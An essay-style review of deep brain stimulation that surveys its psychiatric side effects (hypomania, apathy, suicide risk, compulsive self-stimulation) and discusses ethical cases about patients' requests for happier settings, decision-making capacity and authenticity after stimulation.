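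Two possible explanations for this rise are withdrawal from dopamine drugs and a direct effect of the current, but the study of 367 patients found an association with neither. Parkinson's disease can itself cause apathy as it progresses, and neither cohort had a comparison group without stimulation. EARLYSTIM did, and the change in apathy did not differ between its groups. The evidence that stimulation causes lasting apathy is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can cause hypomania, which doctors can switch on and off. Santin and colleagues add that patients whose impulse control improved tended to be more apathetic afterwards. Cutting medication to stop compulsive behaviour such as gambling may also leave a patient with little motivation for other activities.

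### Suicide after surgery

Early reports of suicides among patients whose movement had improved caused particular alarm. *A multicentre study on suicide outcomes following subthalamic stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2008) surveyed surgical centres and found 24 suicides (0.45%) and 48 attempts (0.90%) among 5,311 patients.

Later comparisons have not confirmed that stimulation raises the risk of suicide. *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms* cites a randomized trial that found no increase in 255 patients given stimulation compared with 299 on medication alone. But at the rate in the survey, a group of 255 would have about one suicide, so the trial could easily miss a real difference. *Comparison of Globus Pallidus Interna and Subthalamic Nucleus in Deep Brain Stimulation* reports new suicidal thoughts, which are more common than suicide, in 1.9% of patients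 with stimulation and 0.9% with medication, a difference that chance could explain. Du, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Parkinson's Disease-Related Risk of Suicide and Effect of Deep Brain Stimulation*, pooled the available studies and also found no significant difference.

Even the baseline suicide risk in Parkinson's disease is disputed. Du and colleagues estimate that people with the disease die by suicide about 1.6 times as often as expected, whereas *Suicidality Associated With Deep Brain Stimulation in Extrapyramidal Diseases* puts their risk well below the general population's. Stimulation could still increase the risk slightly, but nobody has shown convincingly that it does.

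### When the target is already psychiatric

Stimulating the brain to treat a psychiatric illness can also raise mood as a side effect. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder* reports that transient hypomania is the most common side effect of stimulation for obsessive compulsive disorder.

*Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a 28-year-old man who had been ill for eight years. Stimulation through one contact made him hypomanic and hypersexual, and this worsened at 3 volts or more during long-term treatment. When his doctors lowered the stimulation to 1 volt, the hypomania subsided and his libido returned to its earlier level.

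A single case can show that a reaction is possible, but not how common it is, and doctors are more likely to publish striking cases. The cause can also be uncertain. Piasecki and Jefferson's own patient became irritable, reckless with money and sexually inappropriate about a month after his stimulation began, but he also had bipolar disorder and had stopped taking lithium almost two years earlier. He recovered on an antipsychotic, with no change in voltage. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a mania that continued after the current stopped, so stimulation can't be ruled out as the cause just because a patient doesn't recover as soon as it ends.

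*Predictors of Hypomania During Ventral Capsule/Ventral Striatum Deep Brain Stimulation* reviews 20 patients with severe depression, six of whom also had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their electrodes were in the VC/VS, the reward region that the UCSF team later stimulated in its depression patient. Nine of the 20 had at least one hypomanic episode. That rate may be unusually high because the programming rules favoured electrode contacts that lifted mood immediately.

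The review also examined whether falling depression scores predicted hypomania. The best-fitting statistical model did not include the trend in scores, and the paper concludes that clinicians need not become more cautious as depression lifts. That seems too reassuring, because in a simpler model without the stimulator settings, faster improvement was associated with a higher risk of hypomania. With only 12 episodes in 428 visits, neither model is reliable.

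### Patients with their hand on the dial

Some early stimulators let patients choose how much current they received. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus. The electrode was there to treat chronic pain, according to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, which quotes the case. She soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran it continuously at three-quarters of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength.

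At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current, despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Tests during stimulation found weakness and loss of feeling on the left side of her body. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break. Over two years the compulsion became associated with attacks of anxiety, a feeling of unreality and almost complete inactivity.

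Someone who presses a button all day may not enjoy it. In the early 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath let two patients stimulate various regions of their own brains. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* reports that patients would stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Two patients are very few, but one clear case of pressing for another reason is enough to show that the rate of pressing does not measure enjoyment. In 1972, in work that is now notorious, Heath used a gay patient's brain implant to try to make him have sex with a woman.

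Mind Hacks also mentions a more recent report of self-stimulation, from 2005, in which a man with Parkinson's disease grew fond of a "morphine like" sensation he could produce by switching his subthalamic stimulator off and on.

### Who noticed and who objected

Clinicians and families often see a change before the patient does. Most of the patients Chen and colleagues describe had no insight into their hypomania, and only three mentioned an inner urge to act out. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* recommends asking someone close to the patient, because the patient may be unaware of subtle or passing changes.

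Mosley, Breakspear and colleagues (2018), in *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms*, followed 64 patients and their carers in Brisbane and found that stimulation did not change the burden on carers overall. Some couples had a very different experience. A psychiatrist in the same research programme interviewed ten patients who had developed serious behavioural problems, and separately interviewed their spouses. All ten patients had recovered after changes to their stimulation, which in one case required a second operation to move an electrode.

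In about half of these cases, the spouse or family reported the changes. One wife complained that her husband was trying to open a nightclub, and police had stopped him riding his mobility scooter on a busy highway. Another described a reserved man who had become forceful and preoccupied with sex. The husband of a woman with outbursts of rage said she thought she was fine, and he was sure she would have been surprised to see herself on video.

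Some patients did not want the change undone. A retired administrator had become crude and irritable, bet on sports and bought a sports car at an online auction. He attributed his urges to boredom and a more active brain, called them an expression of his free will, and added, "woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down". Another man had drunk heavily, assaulted his wife and tried to kill himself after one increase in stimulation. His wife said he loved the energy that higher settings gave him and disliked being turned down, and she compared this to an addiction.

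Patients can resist changes to their stimulation settings even when stimulation does not make them euphoric. *Pathological crying induced by deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Wolf, Abdallat and colleagues, 2017) describes a man whose stimulator caused uncontrollable crying. He was reluctant to let anyone change the settings because his movement had improved.

The Brisbane spouses were good observers, but almost all the couples said later that they had felt unprepared, although every couple had attended an hour-long session that covered psychiatric side effects. One wife said a clearer warning about personality change would have made her seek help sooner. Spouses found the irritability and loss of restraint harder to live with than the disability. Even so, patients and carers said they would choose the operation again.

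The ten couples were picked because they had difficulties, so they cannot show how common such difficulties are. The interviewer had also treated the patients and already believed that stimulation had caused their behaviour. The patients disagreed about whether the behaviour came from the device or from an older, truer self.

### What a controller would have detected

An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease would probably have missed most of these mood changes, because beta power is only weakly linked to mood. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that stimulating the best place for controlling movement may also disturb mood. On average, the contacts that caused hypomania lay within half a millimetre of the depth where beta was strongest, and doctors chose 13 of the 24 for long-term treatment.

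Suppose a controller can adjust a patient's current between 2.0 and 3.0 milliamps, and hypomania begins at 2.7. Each time medication wears off and beta rises, the controller may raise the current above 2.7, and it will lower it only when beta falls. The patient could become hypomanic several times a day while beta stayed close to its target.

Theta, a slower rhythm, was strongest about two millimetres below the contacts that caused hypomania, and the depth at which it peaked helped to predict which contacts would do so. Surgeons might use this to place a lead. But the team recorded theta during surgery, before anyone had become hypomanic, so the recordings do not show that a device could use theta to recognize hypomania as it happens.

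A signal that tracked only obsessions would have carried no information about the libido of the man with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A mood signal would not necessarily have been safer. The man with tremor scored far better on the mood scale at his worst setting, so a controller designed only to improve that score would have kept him there. The UCSF patient's device did not stimulate when amygdala gamma was below a threshold, which gives some protection, but only if hypomania does not itself raise amygdala gamma.

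A pain signal from Portenoy's patient might have shown successful treatment all day. A log of her device use would have revealed the problem, unless the reader mistook heavy use for satisfaction.

The closed-loop trials offer only a little direct evidence on behaviour. The side effects in ADAPT-PD were mostly problems with movement, which is mildly reassuring. However, the main outcome was a movement diary, and because all participants were already stable on continuous stimulation, the trial probably under-represented people who react badly to the current at ordinary settings. The UCSF patient also had disturbed sleep, which her signal did not show.

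The limits on the current help most with reactions that appear quickly. If the maximum current makes a patient burst out laughing within a minute, a clinician who tests it in the clinic has a good chance of seeing this happen. But the retired administrator's behaviour changed a month after his operation, when he was at home with his wife.

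## When a patient feels good and asks for more

Instead of reading a brain signal, a device that regulates mood could ask the patient how they feel, treat the answer as *y*, and keep whichever setting gets the best answer. The patient's answer would be closer to welfare, *W*, than any brain rhythm, and researchers already calibrate their signals for depression against such answers. Yet doctors have refused patients who felt good and asked for more stimulation, or asked to stay as they were.

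### The man who wanted to be a little happier

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and generalized anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, had relieved his symptoms fairly well. When his stimulator needed a new battery, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts. At each setting, the man rated his well-being, anxiety and inner tension on a scale from 1 to 10.

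| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts (agreed setting) | about normal | about normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | 0 (none at all) |
| 5 volts | ecstasy, "a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control and his anxiety came back. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts.

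The ratings favour 4 volts. Let *h* be happiness and *a* anxiety, and suppose a controller picks the setting with the highest value of

*h* − *k* × *a*

where *k* is any positive number that says how much anxiety matters compared with happiness. At 4 volts the result is 10, whatever *k* is. No setting can score higher, because happiness cannot exceed 10 and anxiety cannot fall below zero. A controller that looked only at happiness, or only at anxiety, would also prefer 4 volts to 3. High inner tension at 4 volts could have changed the result, but that seems unlikely in a man who felt no anxiety.

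The case for 3 volts therefore rests on things these scales did not measure, including battery life and the idea of a normal mood. The battery cost $5,000 and would have run down sooner at a higher voltage. As for mood, a controller would choose 3 volts if someone gave it a target such as 5 out of 10 for happiness. But nothing in the man's ratings showed that 10 was too happy, so someone would have to choose the target based on their own view of how happy a person should be.

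There was also a safety argument, although the account does not mention it. The setting the man rated best was only one volt below the one that produced near-uncontrollable ecstasy. He gave the ratings during a single session, and the same setting might have felt quite different after a bad night or a change of medication.

The next day, before going home, the man asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He told him that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that a person should leave room for mood to swing both ways and for good events to feel good.

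This is a reasonable argument against 4 volts, since someone who already rates his happiness at 10 can't rate a good day any higher. It is a weaker argument against the small increase the man asked for. He also made the request at 3 volts, the setting both of them had accepted as normal, so it is hard to dismiss the request as a product of euphoria.

Synofzik published the case in 2012 with the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer and the ethicist Joseph Fins. According to Nautilus, they argued that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it, and that patients don't calibrate their own pacemakers either. Frank objects that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, whereas everyone is an expert on their own disposition. The man knew best how he felt at each voltage, but he was less able to tell what several weeks at a higher one would do to his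 judgement or his spending, since people with hypomania often do not recognize it.

The three doctors did not think it was necessarily wrong to make someone happier with a stimulator. They objected that nobody had shown it to be good for the person and that it was expensive. The system cost $20,000, and the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000. Those costs are a reason not to implant stimulators in healthy people, but they matter much less for a man who already has one. For him, a slightly higher voltage would mainly mean an earlier battery change, which requires a small operation.

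The lack of evidence matters more, but Synofzik could have collected some by raising the voltage slightly for two weeks and then asking the man, and someone close to him, how things had gone. Refusing also had a downside, because the man soon stopped coming to his check-ups and lost touch, so his doctors could no longer watch for the harms that worried them.

### The woman whose compulsions stayed

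In the Tübingen case, stimulation had at least relieved the illness. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a harder case that the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described to a Dutch newspaper. A young woman received a stimulator for OCD. Her compulsions did not lessen straight after the operation, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy. She asked Denys to keep that setting because she finally felt well. He replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, "not to make you happy", and switched the device off.

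Denys thought that psychiatrists who did otherwise would be trading in happiness instead of relieving suffering. Whether the woman's request falls outside medicine depends on how health is defined. The philosophers Christopher Boorse and Norman Daniels define it as normal functioning for the species, and on that definition a happier patient with the same compulsions is no healthier. Lennart Nordenfelt defines complete health as being able to realize one's vital goals under accepted circumstances, and happiness is a common goal. The World Health Organization's definition, "complete physical, mental and social well-being", would bring nearly any request within medicine.

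Schermer concludes that the goals of medicine do not settle the case but leave doctors some discretion. Doctors have no special training in how people should live, and their skills are scarce. They may also be permitted to do something without being obliged to, which is why refusing to reshape a nose differs from refusing to remove an appendix. This helps explain why Denys was entitled to say no, but it does not show whether the woman was better off afterwards.

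### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds, and each gives a different account of what the setting did for her.

- On a mental-state theory, only a person's experience of their life matters. In the classical version, hedonism, that means pleasure and the absence of pain. The setting made her life better, and it makes no difference that a current produced the feeling.
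- On a preference theory, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, usually with the proviso that they are well informed. She wanted the setting to stay, but presumably she also still wanted to be rid of her compulsions, which was why she had the operation.
- On an objective theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If her compulsions still kept her from work and from close relationships, little had improved.

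The best-known argument against mental-state theories is Robert Nozick's experience machine. Nozick imagined a machine that could be attached to the brain and supply any experience a person wanted. He thought people would refuse to spend their lives connected to it, because they want to do things, be a certain kind of person and be in contact with reality, as well as have those experiences. Schermer applies this argument to the woman with OCD, whose stimulator made her happy although nothing in her circumstances gave her a reason to be. The objection may be stronger in her case, because the stimulator supplied only a feeling, without even the imaginary achievements that Nozick's machine would provide.

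The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because Nozick's machine replaces a person's real life, whereas Denys's patient would have kept the same life at either setting. She also need not have been deceived, since she could see that she still had her compulsions. People who reject the machine prefer a real life to an illusion, but she had to choose whether to be happy or miserable while having the same compulsions.

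If those were the only two options, it is hard to find a theory of well-being on which she was better off with the device off. She felt better with it on and preferred it that way. Her work and relationships would have been no worse, unless the happiness made her stop trying to get well or led her to do something rash. Some objective theories might also count being cheerful about a life that is going very badly as bad in itself, but it is a lot to expect someone to live that life without the cheerfulness.

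Schermer prefers L. W. Sumner's theory, which falls between the mental-state and preference views and identifies well-being with "authentic happiness". A person has it when they judge that their life is going well on balance, experience it as satisfying, know the truth about their circumstances, and hold values that are really their own. On this theory, a doctor should ask how the patient judges their life, because "I finally feel well" reports only a mood.

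Schermer doubts that the woman would have passed this test. Once she understood that the current had caused her mood and that her compulsions were as bad as ever, she would probably have concluded that the stimulation added little to her life. This prediction may well be right, but the doctor could have asked her. Schermer accepts that the woman might have answered differently, and that if she were well informed and still judged her life better with the stimulation, it would have improved her well-being.

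That possibility is why the refusal could be called paternalistic. If the team had tried every alternative and weighed the risks, a doctor who insisted on switching the device off would be making her suffer because he thought her kind of happiness was not valuable enough. Schermer raises this objection but still thinks stopping was justified in general, because this kind of mood enhancement usually does not improve well-being and because even a competent patient's request does not oblige a doctor to provide treatment.

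A better defence of Denys is that there were probably other settings left to try. The woman's compulsions had not diminished directly after surgery, and finding good settings for OCD can take months. Leaving her at the first setting that felt good might have kept her from finding one that also treated the illness. This is a reason to say "not yet" and promise to return to the happy setting if nothing better turned up. It does not support the reason Denys gave, which would apply even after every other setting had failed.

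### When the symptom score is wrong

Denys's rule also assumes that doctors can tell when they have relieved a patient's complaints, but a study he later co-wrote makes this look less certain. For *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015) interviewed 18 people with stimulators in the nucleus accumbens. Clinicians count such patients as responders if their score on the Yale-Brown Obsessive-Compulsive Scale (Y-BOCS) falls by at least 35%. Eleven of the 18 met this standard, but some of the others said their lives had become much more bearable, and one said DBS had saved their life.

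On this scale, a patient who goes from 16 hours of compulsions a day to 9 gets the same score for time spent. The scale also gives too little weight to how frightened people are while they carry out a ritual. It does not count avoidance, so a patient who never leaves the house, and therefore has less to wash off, may score better than one who goes out. A doctor who switched off every setting that failed to lower the score would have taken treatment away from the person who said it had saved their life. Some non-responders also feel worse after the stimulation is switched off than they did before treatment.

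Another participant, by contrast, remembered a setting at which they still washed their hands in boiling water but sang while doing it, and added, "That's crazy, right?!" Their mood rating would have been excellent while they were scalding their hands. Seven participants had brief hypomanic phases, mostly after a voltage increase, and most of the seven enjoyed these phases and wished they had lasted longer.

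The interviews show that both kinds of mismatch occur but not how common they are, because De Haan and colleagues chose their participants for variety and had no comparison group. Symptom scores and reported happiness are both proxies, and a doctor who trusts one over the other has to explain why it is more reliable in that case. This is easy to explain in the singing patient's case, because scalded hands are bad on almost any theory of well-being. Reported happiness is surely the better guide for the patient whose hours of ritual stayed roughly the same but who no longer wanted to die.

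Another question is whose welfare to include. The participants' partners were often less pleased with the changes than the participants were. De Haan and colleagues ask what a therapist should do if a patient is perfectly happy but loses a partner and contact with their children. They say therapists already face such questions when a patient asks for more voltage.

### Less pain or more pleasure

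Researchers who treat depression disagree about which feeling to aim for. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered DBS for depression with the surgeon Andres Lozano, thinks depression is a form of psychic pain, an active negative process that treatment has to stop. She told Frank that it was not her job to make people happy. She brings them up "from minus 10 to 0", and what they do after that is up to them.

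Mayberg's target is the subcallosal cingulate. Nautilus describes her first operation, in May 2003. The team told the patient, a former nurse, to report anything she noticed. Nothing happened at the lowest contact, even at 9 volts. At the next contact, at 6 volts, she felt a sudden great calm and asked whether they were doing something to her. She compared the feeling to seeing the first shoots after a long winter. It vanished when they turned the current off. In later patients, this kind of immediate lift made improvement over the following months more likely, but the lasting effect came gradually and had nothing to do with euphoria. One woman who had once had a drinking problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to tell her that the feeling would not come.

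Schlaepfer, Synofzik's co-author, thinks the central symptom of depression is anhedonia. On this view people get better only when they can enjoy and want things again, since desire drives much of the rest of mental life. Schlaepfer and the surgeon Volker Coenen therefore stimulate the reward system. Mayberg calls this trying to "inject positive" and predicts that patients will demand more and more current, as Portenoy's patient did when she controlled the dial. Schlaepfer replies that his group has never seen hypomania in patients stimulated in the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway of the reward system. Too much current there caused, at worst, a tingling like that from too much coffee. This record is reassuring about one site but not about the reward circuitry in general, given how often VC/VS stimulation made depressed patients hypomanic.

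A controller that reduces distress can stop when none is left, but one that increases pleasure needs someone to choose a stopping point, because pleasure has no obvious upper limit. This favours Mayberg's target, but only to a degree. In Tübingen, the setting that removed all the man's anxiety also made him feel high, so a controller that only removed distress would also have chosen 4 volts.

A more careful version of Schlaepfer's target is the ability to feel pleasure, which is different from feeling it all the time. A person who has recovered from anhedonia enjoys a meal or a visit from a friend and then returns to an ordinary mood. A device with this target would have to measure how much mood rises when something good happens, not its average level. A permanent 10 would count as a failure, because nothing could raise it further. This fits what Synofzik told his patient about leaving room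 for good events, so Schlaepfer did not contradict himself by helping to defend the refusal.

The sham-controlled trials do not settle the matter, because the large ones failed in both Mayberg's region and the reward circuitry. Part of the disagreement is over what the word "depression" means. Mayberg accepts that people with anhedonia might benefit from an electrode in the reward system, but does not think they have depression unless they are also in psychic pain. A patient who was no longer in pain but still enjoyed nothing would be at zero on Mayberg's scale but still ill by Schlaepfer's standard.

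### Which state's answer counts

Even when doctors ask the right question, the patient's answer may depend on the stimulation. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a Dutch case report by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and others, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after his operation, stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus had made him manic. He was chaotic and grandiose, ran up serious debts, and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabilizer did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight returned, but he could no longer move well enough to leave his bed.

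Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that as the disease progressed, the margin between too little movement and too little restraint shrank until there was none. The lowest current that let him move already made him manic, so even a perfect controller would have had no acceptable setting. He could either live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or live on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself.

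His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, the only state in which they considered him competent. He chose to have the stimulation and stay on the ward, giving up his own judgement so that he could move. They had him legally committed, in accordance with his wishes.

Some philosophers have read his decision as a matter of autonomy and others as a matter of authenticity. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, finds such competing readings somewhat speculative. People who consent to a treatment can normally change their minds, but he could no longer competently do so once the current was on. To ask him again, his doctors would have had to switch it off and wait for its effects to wear off, leaving him unable to move in the meantime.

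*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) uses this case to show that stimulation can move a patient across the threshold of legal capacity, in either direction. In England and Wales, a patient has capacity for a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. If a patient with a stimulator fails this test, Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors change the device's state and test again. If the patient has capacity in only one state, the choice they make in that state counts.

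The harder cases are those in which the patient is competent both times and gives different answers. Meier and D'Sa imagine Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she turns down a difficult operation that might remove the cancer. With it off, she feels able to face it. She understands her options equally well in both states. Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to proceed:

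- Follow the answer from the state the patient is usually in.
- Follow the latest answer.
- Follow the earliest answer.
- Record the patient's reasons in each state, show them to the patient in the other, and ask again.
- Change the treatment options until the patient makes the same choice in both states.

Doctors now usually follow the patient's latest answer, but it may come from a state in which the patient spends very little time. The earliest answer allows the least time for reflection, and letting it override a later competent decision would require a change in the law. Showing patients their own reasons is probably the most informative method, but it is slow, and patients can't judge those reasons from a neutral state because the stimulation is always either on or off. Changing the options works only if doctors can find one that suits both states without taking away the patient's real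 choices. Meier and D'Sa do not choose among these approaches, because they think doing so would require a theory of the authentic self.

They wrote these rules for decisions about other treatments, such as Ruth's cancer surgery. When the decision is about the stimulator itself, the first rule becomes circular, because the patient's choice determines what their usual state will be. The other rules still help. The man in Tübingen had in effect done a small cross-check, since he tried the higher settings and asked for more after coming back down. The woman with OCD could have been asked about her happy setting both while she was in it and after a few days without it. If she had wanted it both times, Denys would have found her request much harder to refuse.

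Meier and D'Sa warn that such checks suit psychiatric patients less well, because switching off the current may bring back extreme distress or put someone in danger. A competent patient may also refuse to have the device changed, and doctors may not hold that refusal against them when deciding on treatment.

Adaptive stimulators add a difficulty because they may have no usual state. If a Parkinson's patient's current rises whenever a pill wears off, the patient might give one answer at eleven in the morning and another at noon, even though nobody changed the settings. The doctor would at least need to know the current at the time of each answer. The doctor could sensibly ask at the lower and upper limits that clinicians set on the current, after holding it at each limit long enough for the effects on mood to appear.

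## Authenticity and agency in people with stimulators

When a patient wants one thing with the stimulator on and another with it off, a doctor who means to follow the patient's wishes needs some idea of which ones are authentic. Closed-loop devices also raise a question about agency, because a device that adjusts someone's mood without their input may leave them unsure how much control they have. Most of the evidence on authenticity and agency comes from interviews, usually with people who have open-loop stimulators.

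### What patients say about themselves

For *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease one to six years after their operations. Eight had felt estranged from themselves, at least occasionally. The worst affected was a woman who became manic after her surgery and tried to kill herself. She said "I can't be the real me anymore", and her children told her they didn't recognize her because she had become so impulsive. She hated the device and wished she could pull it out.

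Gilbert and colleagues call this "deteriorative" estrangement, in which a person feels a loss of control. More patients had "restorative" estrangement, in which they regained abilities they had lost to the illness but in some ways no longer recognized themselves. One woman felt 15 years younger and so strong that she tried to move a pool table. She ruptured a disc and spent two months in a wheelchair. A man said DBS had let him be what he was, but sudden fits of emotion also made him feel he had lost his true self.

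How patients saw their illness seemed to matter. The four who said Parkinson's had not intruded on their lives reported no estrangement, while eight of the other 13 did. (The remaining five gave accounts too unclear to classify.) Gilbert and colleagues call this a strong correlation. If the five unclear cases count as not estranged, then nine of the 17 were not, and the probability that all four would fall among those nine by luck is

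(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (17 × 16 × 15 × 14) ≈ 0.05

That is suggestive, but the patients were describing their earlier attitudes years later, when they already knew how the operation had turned out.

People with OCD tend to give happier accounts. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, asked the 18 Dutch patients from the previous section whether they had changed as a person. Thirteen felt more like themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less herself. One woman said her compulsions used to stand in front of her, and now she was in front. But some of the 13 found particular changes foreign, such as changes in their libido or assertiveness.

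The question of whether patients had changed turned out to be ambiguous. Some said they had changed completely because they had become who they really were, while others gave the same reason for saying they had not changed at all. A yes-or-no questionnaire item would have counted these as opposite answers. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a method that avoids this problem. Parkinson's patients name the characteristics that matter to them, then rate how far they show each one before surgery and 6 and 12 months afterwards.

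Results for depression look more like those for OCD. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports interviews with six patients and five caregivers before the operation and again nine months after stimulation began, so the comparison did not rely on memory alone. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before the illness, though still far from the person they wanted to be. Not all Parkinson's patients feel estranged, either. In *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, one participant cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

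The illnesses may explain part of the difference. People with OCD usually know that their compulsions make no sense, so losing them can feel like getting rid of something foreign. In Parkinson's disease, the treatment is meant to improve movement, and patients don't ask for any change in character that comes with it. But the studies also differ in other ways. Gilbert and colleagues set out to study estrangement. In the OCD study, therapists recommended some participants because they were good at describing their experiences, and the patients had cognitive behavioural therapy alongside the stimulation. None of these studies can show what share of patients feel estranged.

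### Deciding which traits are a person's own

One of the OCD patients, whom de Haan and colleagues call Adrian, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a change is authentic. He developed OCD at 13 and lived with it for about 50 years. By his own estimate, stimulation removed 95% of his compulsions. He became open and spontaneous, started going to parties with his wife, and switched from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He calls himself "Adrian-1" before the operation and "Adrian-2" after it, and believes that Adrian-2 is the man he would have been without the illness. His wife is glad that he suffers less, but she says he often behaves inappropriately and is not the man she married.

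Many patients talk as if being authentic meant being true to an earlier self. A man in *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* said he was "back to me again". This makes good sense for someone who fell ill at 60 and can remember what they were like at 55. It is little help to Adrian, who has no healthy adult self to go back to. He looks for evidence in the habits he now shares with his father, which is ingenious, but those habits could support almost any conclusion. An earlier self is also an odd standard for people without implants, since they change a good deal in 50 years and nobody thinks they should change back.

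The philosopher David DeGrazia and the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that people can remake themselves, so a new trait can be a person's own if they endorse it on reflection and understand where it came from. Understanding the source matters because someone who credits their new confidence to a promotion might feel differently after learning that it comes from an electrode. Adrian easily meets both conditions, because he knows what the stimulator did and is delighted with it.

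Endorsement is a less reliable test of authenticity when stimulation affects the person's reflection as well as the trait. De Haan and colleagues compare this to drunkenness, since a drunk person rarely sees their condition as a problem. They cite a study of 40 Parkinson's patients in which relatives found the patients less thoughtful and more impulsive three months after surgery, while the patients reported no such change. The retired administrator in Brisbane also endorsed his urges, even though he traced them partly to a more active brain. If his endorsement is enough to pass the test, the test is too easy. Requiring the person to endorse the trait at a lower setting as well would make it stricter.

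Liking a change is also different from recognizing it as one's own. A person can dislike their new bluntness and still see it as their true self, or enjoy a burst of energy that feels like somebody else's. For this reason, *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* argues that asking patients whether they like a change gives only a superficial idea of why it matters to them.

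Another approach starts from the story a person tells about their life. The philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that a sudden change threatens identity when it breaks that story, and that patients can repair the break by making the change part of the story, since they chose the operation. De Haan and colleagues reply that a determined person can fit nearly any change into their story. A patient and their family might work hard to accept a new temper that a clinician could have removed by changing the stimulator's settings.

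Françoise Baylis also thinks of identity as a story that people negotiate with those around them. In *I Am Who I Am* she rejects the claim that DBS threatens identity. She argues that it is false, because identity always changes, and misdirected, because people with disabilities have more to fear from other people's attitudes than from DBS. The claim is trivially true if it means only that a dramatic event can alter someone's story. Baylis would worry about a device that left someone unable to take part in shaping their own life. This loss of agency could happen to a person who felt perfectly authentic.

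Felicitas Kraemer takes the feelings themselves more seriously, and two patients from an earlier study of Parkinson's disease show why. A 48-year-old man felt that he had been asleep during the years of his illness and was now taking his life back. A 38-year-old journalist could move much better after her operation but felt like a machine, and she missed the purpose that struggling against the disease had given her. The man regained both his autonomy and the feeling of being authentic. Kraemer thinks the two can also conflict, as they did for the Dutch patient who chose to live on a psychiatric ward so that he could move. If he felt most like himself while manic, he could be authentic only when he was unable to make competent decisions. His doctors put autonomy first by asking him to choose while the current was off. That seems right, because feeling like oneself, however strongly, does not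 show that a person understands what they are agreeing to.

*Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) combines parts of these views. It allows radical change to be authentic, provided enough of the person's values and characteristics persist for them to make sense of the change as their own development. It also separates traits from values. A new taste in music may be foreign to the person but harmless, whereas a change in what they care about is more serious because they will base later decisions on it, including decisions about the stimulator.

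This is probably the most useful distinction for a doctor. It suggests worrying less about a patient's new taste for Johnny Cash than about a patient who no longer minds losing touch with their children. It also fits the OCD interviews, where patients found some of their new behaviour foreign but did not think their values had changed. Patients might not notice a change in their own values, but doctors and relatives can usually look for one by comparing what the patient says and does now with what they said and did before the operation.

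### How good the evidence of personality change is

Philosophers have written a great deal about whether DBS changes who patients are, based on few patients. Frederic Gilbert, who led the Parkinson's interviews, has made this criticism most forcefully, together with John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen. Pugh and colleagues report that, in the three critics' review, only 12.5% of the first-hand studies provided significant evidence linking DBS to changes in personality, identity, autonomy, authenticity, agency or self. Eight primary studies had looked into such changes, and none had a control group, so the changes might come from recovery itself. A patient who is suddenly well may struggle to fit back into a marriage or a job, and old psychiatric symptoms may become noticeable once the tremor no longer hides them. The critics also fear that speculation will put people off a treatment that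 could help them.

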